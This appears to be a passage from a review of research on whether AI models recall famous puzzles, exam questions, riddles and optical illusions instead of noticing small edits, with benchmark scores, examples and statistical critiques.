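GPT-4.5 fell from 91 per cent on the original image problems to 18 per cent on the altered ones, o1 from 90 to 19 and GPT-4o from 87 to 15. Most of the image problems have only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored close to 50 per cent. Scores this far below chance mean that the models kept giving the old answer, since errors in reading the images would not alone produce them. Yan and colleagues observed that these OpenAI models were also much more likely to identify the illusion behind the picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did not identify it,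 and scored only 58 per cent on the originals but 34 per cent on the altered problems.

### Ambiguous edits and disputed answers

Some altered problems do not have the single clear answer that their writers intended. In one RoR-Bench problem, a police officer running at 5 metres per second chases a thief who is 100 metres ahead and runs at 3 metres per second. The officer gains 2 metres every second and catches the thief after 50 seconds. The altered version adds that the thief has not noticed the officer. Its answer key gives 20 seconds, which is correct only if the thief stands still, but the thief could be running without knowing that anyone is following.

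In another problem the old answer is still correct. Four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river share one swimming ring, which holds two. If everyone has to use the ring, it must go back and forth, and the fastest plan takes 17 minutes. In the altered version only non-swimmers need the ring, and three of the four can swim, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. But the question is still how they can all cross within 17 minutes, so a model that recites the old plan answers correctly, even though it has probably missed the change.

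PHANTOM RECALL includes a similar variant of the riddle in which a condemned man must choose between rooms containing a fire, armed killers, and lions that have not eaten for three years. In the original, he picks the lions because they must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still chose the lions and said they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone, which is false after three days. According to the answer key, the room with the fires is safest because they are in a fireplace. That is debatable, since the prompt describes the room as "full of fireplace of raging fires", but the models' reasoning is wrong either way.

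Yan and colleagues checked the marking of 314 answers by o1, covering both versions of the text problems, and found 20 where the mark was arguable. In 12 of these o1 had partly noticed the change but assumed something else, in seven it had given a different valid answer, and in one the marker had made a mistake. If all 20 concerned altered problems and deserved full credit, o1's score on the altered problems would rise from 30 to about 43 per cent, still half its score on the originals. The gap also persisted on a subset of problems with easily verified answers, where DeepSeek R1 scored 92 per cent on the originals and 37 per cent on the altered versions.

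Translation adds further ambiguity. English speakers told Yan and colleagues that a "drifting" boat might still have its engine on, though the Chinese word rules that out. Cars that travel "in opposite directions" may be approaching each other or moving apart. When the researchers removed this ambiguity by placing one car in an eastern city heading east and the other in a western city heading west, o1 still calculated when they would meet.

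Disputed answer keys are more likely to affect PHANTOM RECALL's scores. Its graders had to judge each answer against the key, even if another answer was plausible, and mark it wrong when in doubt. However, PHANTOM RECALL did revise questions when a model gave an unintended but valid answer.

### Could the models have assumed a mistake?

Malek and colleagues' third version, which changes the setting, shows that a model can do the easy reasoning, but not whether it overlooked the edit in the familiar setting or deliberately ignored it. A model that treats a trivialised variant as a misprint of the famous puzzle will do better once the setting changes, because there is no longer a famous puzzle to correct it to.

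In 12 of its written solutions, o1 partly noticed a change but assumed something else. These make up about a tenth of its wrong answers on the altered text problems. Assuming that the change was a mistake therefore explains some of the failures, but most of o1's solutions do not mention the change at all.

In one PHANTOM RECALL item, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The task is to find the probability of a head-on collision, which is zero if every ant goes clockwise. In the original puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random. The ants avoid a collision only if all three choose the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is three quarters. Three models gave that answer for the variant, and one of them stated that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That model disclosed its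 correction, and the correction is reasonable because picking a single fixed direction at random makes no sense.

The boat problem suggests that more evidence of a deliberate change can help. o1 failed when the English prompt said only "floating" or only "drifting", but recognised the altered condition when both words appeared. The second odd word may have helped by making a mistake in the prompt seem less likely, but this is a single example, and a clearer description might have helped for other reasons.

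A model may also assume that every question has an answer. After editing, 32 of the RoR-Bench text problems have no solution, such as one about which way the smoke from an electric train blows. No model recognised more than 14 per cent of these as unsolvable. Yan and colleagues then combined the instruction to read literally with one worked example of another unsolvable problem. GPT-4.5 recognised 58 per cent, up from 13, so it could spot many of the impossible conditions once prompted this way. DeepSeek R1 improved only from 3 to 11 per cent.

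Models may also fail because they give too little attention to the changed words. To test this, Yan and colleagues put a long, irrelevant Chinese poem before each problem. If the models were failing because their attention was spread over too much text, the poem should have lowered their accuracy. Across six models, accuracy on the altered problems changed by between −3 and +7 points, with no consistent direction. This is evidence against a general shortage of attention, but a model could still give too little weight to a particular word.

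### Newer models and less famous puzzles

All the scores above come from models released by spring 2025. Three studies from the second half of 2026 used related tests, but none repeated these altered puzzles.

*Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) tested nine models on puzzles that people had written and posted online. The best, GPT-6.1, solved 75 per cent of a shared set of 255, and 17 puzzles were not solved by any model. None of the puzzles had been altered, so the errors can't be put down to missed changes. A late-2026 model can fail a puzzle simply because it is hard, so its result on an altered puzzle still needs to be compared with its result on the original.

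*Load-Bearing Context* (August 2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. When some of the examples were deleted, three leading models still gave answers that could not be derived from the rest. The models may have remembered the published solutions or guessed from languages they knew better, but the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

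Publishing a puzzle's solution does not guarantee that it will influence a model. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (November 2026) removed clues from logic-grid puzzles in a public collection, so that each puzzle had several valid solutions, including the original one. If the models had stored the original solution, they should have favoured it. Three open models gave it only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points more often than their usual search habits predicted, a difference that chance could easily produce.

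It is unknown whether those three models saw the puzzles in training. Even if they did, a puzzle that appears once in a public collection is very different from a famous riddle that has been copied many times. Fascendini and colleagues found that all nine of their models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth" almost word for word, while no model had memorised some of the others. The three sets of altered puzzles from 2025 relied on the originals' fame or on models' success with them, and did not measure whether models had memorised each puzzle.

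## Altered examination questions in mathematics and medicine

Researchers test models on a few public collections of examination questions, and copies circulate online with the answers. When the questions or answers end up in a model's training data, researchers call this training-data contamination. Exam questions also come in types, so a model can learn a stock method for a type without having memorised any single question. Editing the questions can expose recall of either a specific question or a stock method. But most edits also make a question harder or easier, so a lower score on the edited version may have nothing to do with recall.

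### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of it. Each version is solved the same way as the original, so a model that works out its answers should do about as well on both.

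Most of the 25 models did worse, and new numbers lowered their scores more than new names did. The table shows seven of the models. Its last column gives their scores on another version that adds an irrelevant clause, which is discussed below.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
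| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were trying to reproduce solution steps from their training data. The middle column is weak support for that conclusion, because GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's improved.

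The researchers also found it striking that a model's score varied from one set of 100 new questions to the next. For Gemma 2 9B, which averaged 79 per cent, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. But a solver with a fixed 79 per cent chance of getting each question right would show an even wider gap, of about 18 points, so the spread alone is not evidence of recall.

A second problem is that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the 50 new scores against the score on the 100 original questions as if that score were exact. A score of 87 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so good luck on the originals could account for part of a drop. In an appendix, they accept that the drops would not be statistically significant on their critics' assumptions.

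Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the original open models. Their statistical model gave each template its own level of difficulty, so it compared each question with its own variants. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before any correction for the number of models tested. The other 12 may also have been affected, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop.

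Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question with 5 and 40 scores about 2.3 and one with 50 and 400 scores about 4.3. After they controlled for this measure, the change was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the cause, because two models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. However, adding two numbers on request is easier than adding them in the middle of a word problem.

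Different models seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the calculations to a computer, which points to weak arithmetic. The drop in a small Gemma model disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, whose drops they could not explain without learned patterns. Those drops also disappeared under every other prompt format, so the two models may have been sensitive to the format instead.

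Gulati and Wunder (2026) are more open about how little 100 templates can settle. In the more recent *Auditing the Judge*, they gave GSM8K questions with new names and numbers to three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5, 1.8 for Gemma 3 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1.

Gulati and Wunder mainly studied probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. Their probes predicted whether the model's answer was correct. If such a probe relied on signs that the model recognised the question, it should work less well on fresh versions. They measured a probe's performance by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That probability changed by −0.023 for Qwen2.5, +0.029 for Llama 3.1 and −0.011 for Gemma 3, with an uncertainty of about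 0.1 either way.

Gulati and Wunder conclude that the test rules out a large recognition effect but not a small one. This limit on the effect's size applies to the probe's performance, not to the models' accuracy at mathematics. They add that more templates would narrow the uncertainty, but more versions of the same 100 would not. They also cannot show that the models had never seen the fresh versions, which all derive from a public test.

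### A clause that changes nothing

Adding an irrelevant clause to a question lowered accuracy far more than changing its numbers. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

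Adding such a clause lowered the scores of the models in the table by 15 to 63 points compared with changing only the names and numbers. Długosz and colleagues did not retest this version, but chance could not plausibly explain drops that large. The clause adds no step to the solution, although the solver has to recognise that it is irrelevant.

The original solution still gives the right answer here, so a model that ignored the edit and recited it would have scored full marks. The errors therefore don't show that the models were recalling the original problem. They are closer to false alarms, and they probably come from a habit learned from school problems in general, where nearly every number matters. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

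Another of their experiments fits this reading. They put eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, into the prompt. These showed the right method, but most of the models they report hardly improved. A few weaker models did much better.

Some of the clauses are more misleading than others. In one question, a shopper buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question asks what the shopper should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview mistakenly took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The word "if" usually introduces a condition that matters, so this wording might well mislead people too. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people,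 so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from such wording.

### Edits that break the usual method

Changing only the numbers in a problem is a weak test of whether a model checks that its method applies. A model that has memorized the method can insert the new numbers and get the right answer without checking, but it will get the question wrong if an edit makes that method fail. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of edit to the same problems.

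Twelve PhD students edited 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a public collection of American high-school competition problems. They wrote two versions of each problem, changing as little text as possible. Both versions had a different answer from the original, but the original method of solution still worked on only one of them.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the three sit side by side, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still sit side by side, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. This is true for a third of the orders,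 so the answer is 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly observed that the three had to sit together, but stopped there and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of its 20 attempts, and about 30 per cent of its errors were of this kind.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Usual method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
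| o1-preview | 88% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |

The three reasoning models scored almost as well on the edited questions as on the originals when the old method still worked, but about 15 points lower when it did not. All 18 models in the study did worse on the questions where the old method no longer worked than on the originals.

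Small edits that keep the method can still show that a model has memorised particular questions. MetaMath 13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, solved 32 per cent of the original problems from the part of MATH meant for training and 5 per cent of those from the part meant for testing. After such edits, it solved 7 per cent of the training problems and 8 per cent of the test problems, so its apparent advantage on the training problems disappeared. The stronger models did not show this pattern, so for them the useful comparison is with the edits that break the method.

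That comparison has a serious flaw, because the annotators had to make the second edit require harder mathematics, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number so large that checking every case became impractical. Some of the loss must come from this added difficulty. The trivialised puzzles that Malek and colleagues built avoid the problem because they are easier than the originals, so greater difficulty can't explain a lower score on them.

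To look for recall, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to problems that a model had failed only in the harder form. They attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that recall accounted for a substantial minority of the errors. Simple repetition of the old answer was rarer, making up less than a tenth of the errors for all but three models.

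One error is hard to explain unless the model was recalling the original problem. That problem asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation involving n²/4, and the edited one asks for the smallest n that satisfies a similar equation with n²/9. The correct answer to the edited problem is 10, but in 5 of 20 attempts o1-mini solved the equation correctly and then answered "10 and 13", as if the question had still asked for every solution. Greater difficulty can't explain this, since the model had already solved the equation, which was the difficult part.

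Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the edited one. This makes the old method more available without changing the difficulty. With this prompt, the large commercial models solved 24 to 40 per cent of the harder edited problems they had previously got wrong. But they also made new errors on problems they had previously solved, equal in number to 18 to 40 per cent of their earlier errors. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some answers would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway, so not every new error shows that the old solution misled the model.

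ConditionedMath, described below with other work on written reasoning, also adds conditions to competition problems. None of the scores in this section are from a leading model of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from the physics tests described earlier, where GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 lost accuracy on one set of altered problems but not on another.

### Removing the right option

Medical exams now barely distinguish between strong models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 all scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent on 793 questions from the Japanese national examination. These questions were unaltered, so the scores don't measure how much the models relied on recall. Three studies from 2025 tested models, mostly older than these four, on altered medical questions or newly written deceptive ones.

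In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Correct on originals (of 68) | Correct on altered (of 68) | Loss |
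|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

(The paper's text assigns three of these losses to different models than its table does. The figures here are from the table.)

The altered questions require more than the originals, although Bedi and colleagues argued that the clinical reasoning is the same and that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both. A model can answer the original by comparing the options and picking the best one, but to answer the altered version it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, including a second-best treatment that some doctors might defend. The clinician who checked the altered questions rejected almost a third of them, which suggests that such defensible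 alternatives are common.

Simple recall doesn't explain the losses well either. A model that had memorised the correct option would find it missing, which should lead it to "None of the other answers". A model that had memorised only the letter of the correct option would also be right if the replacement kept the same letter. The errors look more like models choosing whichever option best fits the case. That shortcut could be dangerous in a hospital, but it doesn't require any memory of the question. A useful control would make the same replacement in newly written questions that no model could have seen. If accuracy fell just as much there, the format would be the cause.

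The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, dropped the least. Either explanation could account for this, since longer reasoning could help a model resist a familiar answer or rule out the other options one by one.

### Cases written to defeat habit

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote new questions instead of editing old ones for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025). Their test, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice cases built around what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from seeing a better one.

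Some cases combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. One patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally raise the possibility of a brain bleed, but has no brain. Other cases include a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and a reason that threshold does not apply. In 53 of the cases, the options include asking for more information. Three physicians voted on each question, and it was kept only if a majority thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

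Five physicians averaged 66 per cent. The best models were DeepSeek R1 with 52 per cent, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50, and o1 with 48. In the case of the missing brain, GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible because the patient's brain activity was abnormal. For a patient with amputated limbs and a questionable blood-pressure reading, o1's answer was to measure it again on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist.

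These examples look like habitual answers, but the scores don't measure how often habit was the cause. No case has a matching version without the misleading cue, so there is no drop in accuracy to measure. Models did much better on the 254 conventional questions that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, but those questions cover different material. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established that the test measures the Einstellung effect. Low scores can also have simpler causes, as with three specialised medical models that scored close to zero, well below guessing, because their answers went off topic.

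On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians chose the wrong answer. DeepSeek R1 averaged 51 per cent on these 20, almost the same as its score on the whole test. If the same general difficulty were holding back both doctors and models, R1 should have done worse on these questions, but with so few of them, its true score could be almost 20 points higher or lower.

Kim and colleagues used the same 20 questions to check for faults in the test. Over 15 runs, R1 was consistently right on nine, consistently wrong on eight and inconsistent on three. They argue that ambiguous or wrongly marked questions would have produced more inconsistent answers. That argument works for ambiguous questions, but a model that reliably gives the right answer to a wrongly marked question will be scored as consistently wrong. They also read the eight questions that both R1 and most of the physicians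 had failed, and found no systematic fault.

### Dilemmas that no longer exist

The clearest medical evidence of recall comes from questions made easier by editing. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and ethical dilemmas. One was the riddle in which a boy is injured in a car crash with his father, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York medical school where some of the team work.

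Another case starts from a standard dilemma in medical ethics, in which parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive. In the altered version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still answered that the doctors should override the parents' refusal.

Greater difficulty can't explain these answers, because each altered question states the fact that settles it. A reader might take "father" in the riddle for a slip, but not the statement that the parents have consented to a transfusion. The advice to override them must come from the usual version of the dilemma, in which they refuse, or from the many discussions of similar cases.

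Soffer and colleagues put each question to seven models ten times, according to a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025). Repeating a question shows whether a model fails it consistently or only occasionally. Readers can't infer from the results how common such failures are in medical ethics, because the team chose these questions to illustrate a weakness they had already noticed.

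## Riddles with the trick removed

Riddles can be made trivial in the same way as those medical dilemmas. In June 2026 Fascendini and colleagues published a systematic test using 30 riddles from the internet. They edited the trick out of each and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

Their leading example is the riddle about the cowboy whose horse is named Friday. In the trick-free twin he arrives on Friday and leaves three days later, on Monday, so a solver who still brings up the horse has raised a false alarm. (In the item that models and people actually saw, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday or Monday.)

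Three other pairs work in the same way.

| Real riddle | Answer | Trick-free twin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people each take one of six eggs, but one egg is still in the basket | The last person took the basket too | Five people each take one of six eggs | One egg is left over |
| It has keys but can't open locks | A piano | It has keys and can open locks | A locksmith |
| It speaks without a mouth and hears without ears | An echo | It speaks with a mouth and hears with ears | A person |

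Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, each time in a new conversation. The prompt called the questions word problems, not riddles, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers and labelled the reasoning as inventive if the model used a trick or an unusual reading, and literal if the model took the question at face value. A person independently marked 240 of the answers and agreed closely with Claude.

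### Opposite errors

On average, the models got 84.9 per cent of the real riddles right and 50.7 per cent of the trick-free twins. People got 50.5 per cent of the real riddles and 80.5 per cent of the twins. The average score over both kinds of question was 68 per cent for models and 66 per cent for people.

| Solver | Real riddles | Trick-free twins | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
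| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74% | 51% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the twins and beat the human average on both kinds of question, so the reversal applies only to the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the real riddles and the lowest on the twins.

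In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the twins, the models applied a trick that the question did not need. Errors of this kind made up about 45 in every 100 answers. In roughly another 5 in 100, the models used a trick and still gave an answer that counted as right.

The models did respond to the edits, though. They reasoned inventively on 83 per cent of the real riddles and 50 per cent of the twins. According to the answer key, 25 of the 30 real riddles (also 83 per cent) and none of the twins require inventive reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues class the answers to the other five real riddles as literal, such as a sponge for the thing that is full of holes but holds water. So the models reasoned inventively about as often as they should have on the real riddles, but far too often on the twins.

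People reasoned inventively on 63 per cent of the real riddles and 12 per cent of the twins, a difference of 52 points, compared with 33 for the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on an estimated 98 per cent of the riddles and 3 per cent of the twins, a much larger difference than people showed. Every other model used a trick on more than a third of the twins.

### How fair is the human comparison?

The participants were adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each wrote answers to six questions, three of each kind, with no time limit. They took the riddle literally in 58 per cent of their errors on real riddles, and in the rest they tried a trick that did not work.

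Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. This removed only eight of 600 answers, so nearly all the participants were apparently new to the riddles they saw. Many of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. The study therefore compares models that probably knew many of the riddles with people who mostly didn't, and it can't show that people who know the cowboy riddle would notice that Friday had become Monday. The question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark suggests that many of them might miss the change.

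After a question or two with an obvious answer, human participants could also guess that some of the questions had no trick, whereas the models were given each question separately. A fairer test would give models the same six questions in one conversation, or give each person only one.

Researchers have also disputed human scores in related work. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do, and argues that the earlier work overestimated people's comprehension and underestimated the models'.

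### What the memory test adds

In the memory test, models had to continue each real riddle from its first 40 per cent. Fascendini and colleagues chose that length after a pilot, because the first 20 per cent often didn't make clear which riddle was meant, and most of the text after the first 60 per cent was a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

The researchers scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as almost word for word. Models that recalled more riddles almost word for word also solved more of the real riddles. To see how recall affected accuracy on the twins, the researchers compared recall of each riddle with accuracy on both of its versions.

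They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 and an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4. Each odds ratio here is the number that multiplies those odds when recall rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the recall scores.

| Question | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Effect from the average score |
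|---|---|---|---|
| Real riddle | 1.43 | 1.10 to 1.84 | 85% rises to about 89% |
| Trick-free twin | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 51% falls to about 44% |

The last column is a rough conversion that shows the size of the effect. One would expect both effects if the models were giving stored answers, but the loss of about 7 points on the twins is small compared with the 34-point gap between the two kinds of question.

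Part of the reason may be that the test fails to detect many riddles the models have memorised. The first 40 per cent of "What do you call a fly without wings?" is about three words, which could begin many different questions. A model can also know the answer to a riddle without being able to recite the riddle. If no model completes a riddle, that is weak evidence that none knew it.

Models may instead have learned a general habit of looking for tricks in anything worded like a riddle, whether or not they know the particular one. The labels can't separate the two explanations, because they count an old trick and a newly invented one alike. Malek and colleagues' count of leftovers from the original solution would distinguish them better, as would a third version of each question that keeps the easy logic but drops the riddle's wording. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not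 identified which features trigger the inventive answers. They also accept that expecting a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question contains one.

A model can memorise a riddle and still correctly answer its twin, the version with the trick removed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word, but Gemini got 86 per cent of the twins right and Claude 35 per cent.

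### Two right answers, and little room to think

Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept only one answer to each question, but when they marked the responses, they found that some questions had more than one good answer. For example, the cowboy in the Sunday version could have arrived just after midnight, stayed the rest of the night and left that morning. In the twin, his horse could be named Sunday even though he leaves on Monday.

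They therefore marked everything twice. Strict scoring accepts only the planned answer, and permissive scoring also accepts listed alternatives that make sense. The figures above use permissive scoring. Under strict scoring, people got 37 per cent of the real riddles and 77 per cent of the twins right, and the gap between the models' scores on the two was slightly larger. The reversal appears under both methods, so changing the rules after seeing the data did not produce it.

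A few twins have problems that neither scoring method fixes. One real riddle asks which is largest out of a circle, a square and a triangle, and the answer is the triangle, because its name has the most letters. The twin offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. "Rectangle" also has the most letters, so a model that applies the old trick still gets the right answer. Another real riddle warns about a railway crossing and then asks the solver to "spell that" without any Rs, which is easy if "that" means the word itself. The twin asks for no Ts, and the planned answer is that the word "that" contains a T. This answer still relies on the old pun, although the answer key lists it as literal. With only 30 pairs, each is worth more than 3 points of a model's score.

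Fascendini and colleagues report that no response used extended reasoning. They turned it off for Qwen3.5, whose requests kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. If those defaults included any hidden reasoning, it might help to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, although Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in the same way and got only 47 per cent of the twins right. The results therefore measure quick answers, and models that reason at length before answering could do much better.

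### Seeing illusions in ordinary pictures

The idea for the riddle study came partly from work on optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew a version in which one line really is much longer. He made similar lookalikes for nine other famous pictures, including an ordinary duck to match the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. He calls such a picture an "illusion-illusion" when a model mistakes it for an illusion.

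He showed the illusions, the lookalikes and some simpler control pictures to eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised most of the real illusions, but also reported most of the lookalikes as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they reported nearly all the lookalikes as illusions. This second result is weaker evidence, because a model could make the same mistake simply by accepting the user's description. The other five models did poorly on all three kinds of picture.

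Ullman was surprised that the three leading models also described some of the control pictures as illusions. He had included the controls only to check that models could compare two lines or two shades of grey. He had no human participants and scored the answers himself, so the study shows that the error exists but gives only a rough idea of how often it happens.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. They used multiple-choice questions and tested 52 people on some of the pictures. For each picture, they asked separately how it looked and what was actually there.

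GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 real illusions, but for only three of the lookalikes of those 21. Claude 3.5 did so for 17 of the real illusions and none of their lookalikes. The human score on the lookalikes was 100 per cent because the most common answer to each question was right, though some people may have answered wrongly.

The controls make Claude's result harder to interpret. Shinozaki and colleagues removed the surrounding shapes that create the illusion but kept the real difference in size or shade. GPT-4o then answered both questions correctly for 11 of 21 pictures, which suggests that the surrounding shapes had contributed to its errors. Claude did so for only 2 of 17, so its errors may have come from difficulty with plain shapes or a tendency to call them equal.

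### Later tests of vision models

The pattern also varies between models. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models on six illusions and on altered versions that reverse the right answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92 per cent on the originals to 5 per cent on the altered versions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 43 to 66 per cent.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 27 illusions and 15 models. To score a point, a model had to answer two opposite questions correctly, such as whether two circles are the same size and whether they differ in size. The controls again left out the shapes that cause the illusion.

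| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% |

GPT-5 lost 87 points when the illusion was altered and 44 points when the control was. It therefore fails on the altered illusions partly because it doesn't report real differences between plain shapes, and the familiar picture makes this much worse. The small Qwen model did badly on the altered pictures with or without the illusion, which suggests that it had trouble detecting the difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that models give the old answer for different reasons.

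They also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. They take the gain as evidence that GPT-5 could see the changes once it stopped relying on memory. But a model that had merely switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would also miss fewer changes and raise more false alarms.

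Two models from autumn 2026 do much better when the question is clear. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the question asked what was physically true, Sonnet gave the illusion's answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Haiku gave it 3 per cent of the time with thinking on and 13 per cent with thinking off. On plain controls with a real difference of 10 per cent, both models chose the right side almost every time, except that Haiku without thinking was right 77 per cent of the time. However, none of the drawings combined misleading surroundings with a real difference, so the study does not repeat Ullman's main test.

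When the question asked how the picture looked, the illusion answers came back. For some figures, such as the Müller-Lyer lines, Sonnet's answers switched sides when Watanabe reversed the arrowheads, so it was using the picture and not just repeating a fixed answer. But the experiment can't rule out that Sonnet was inferring what people usually report about such figures.

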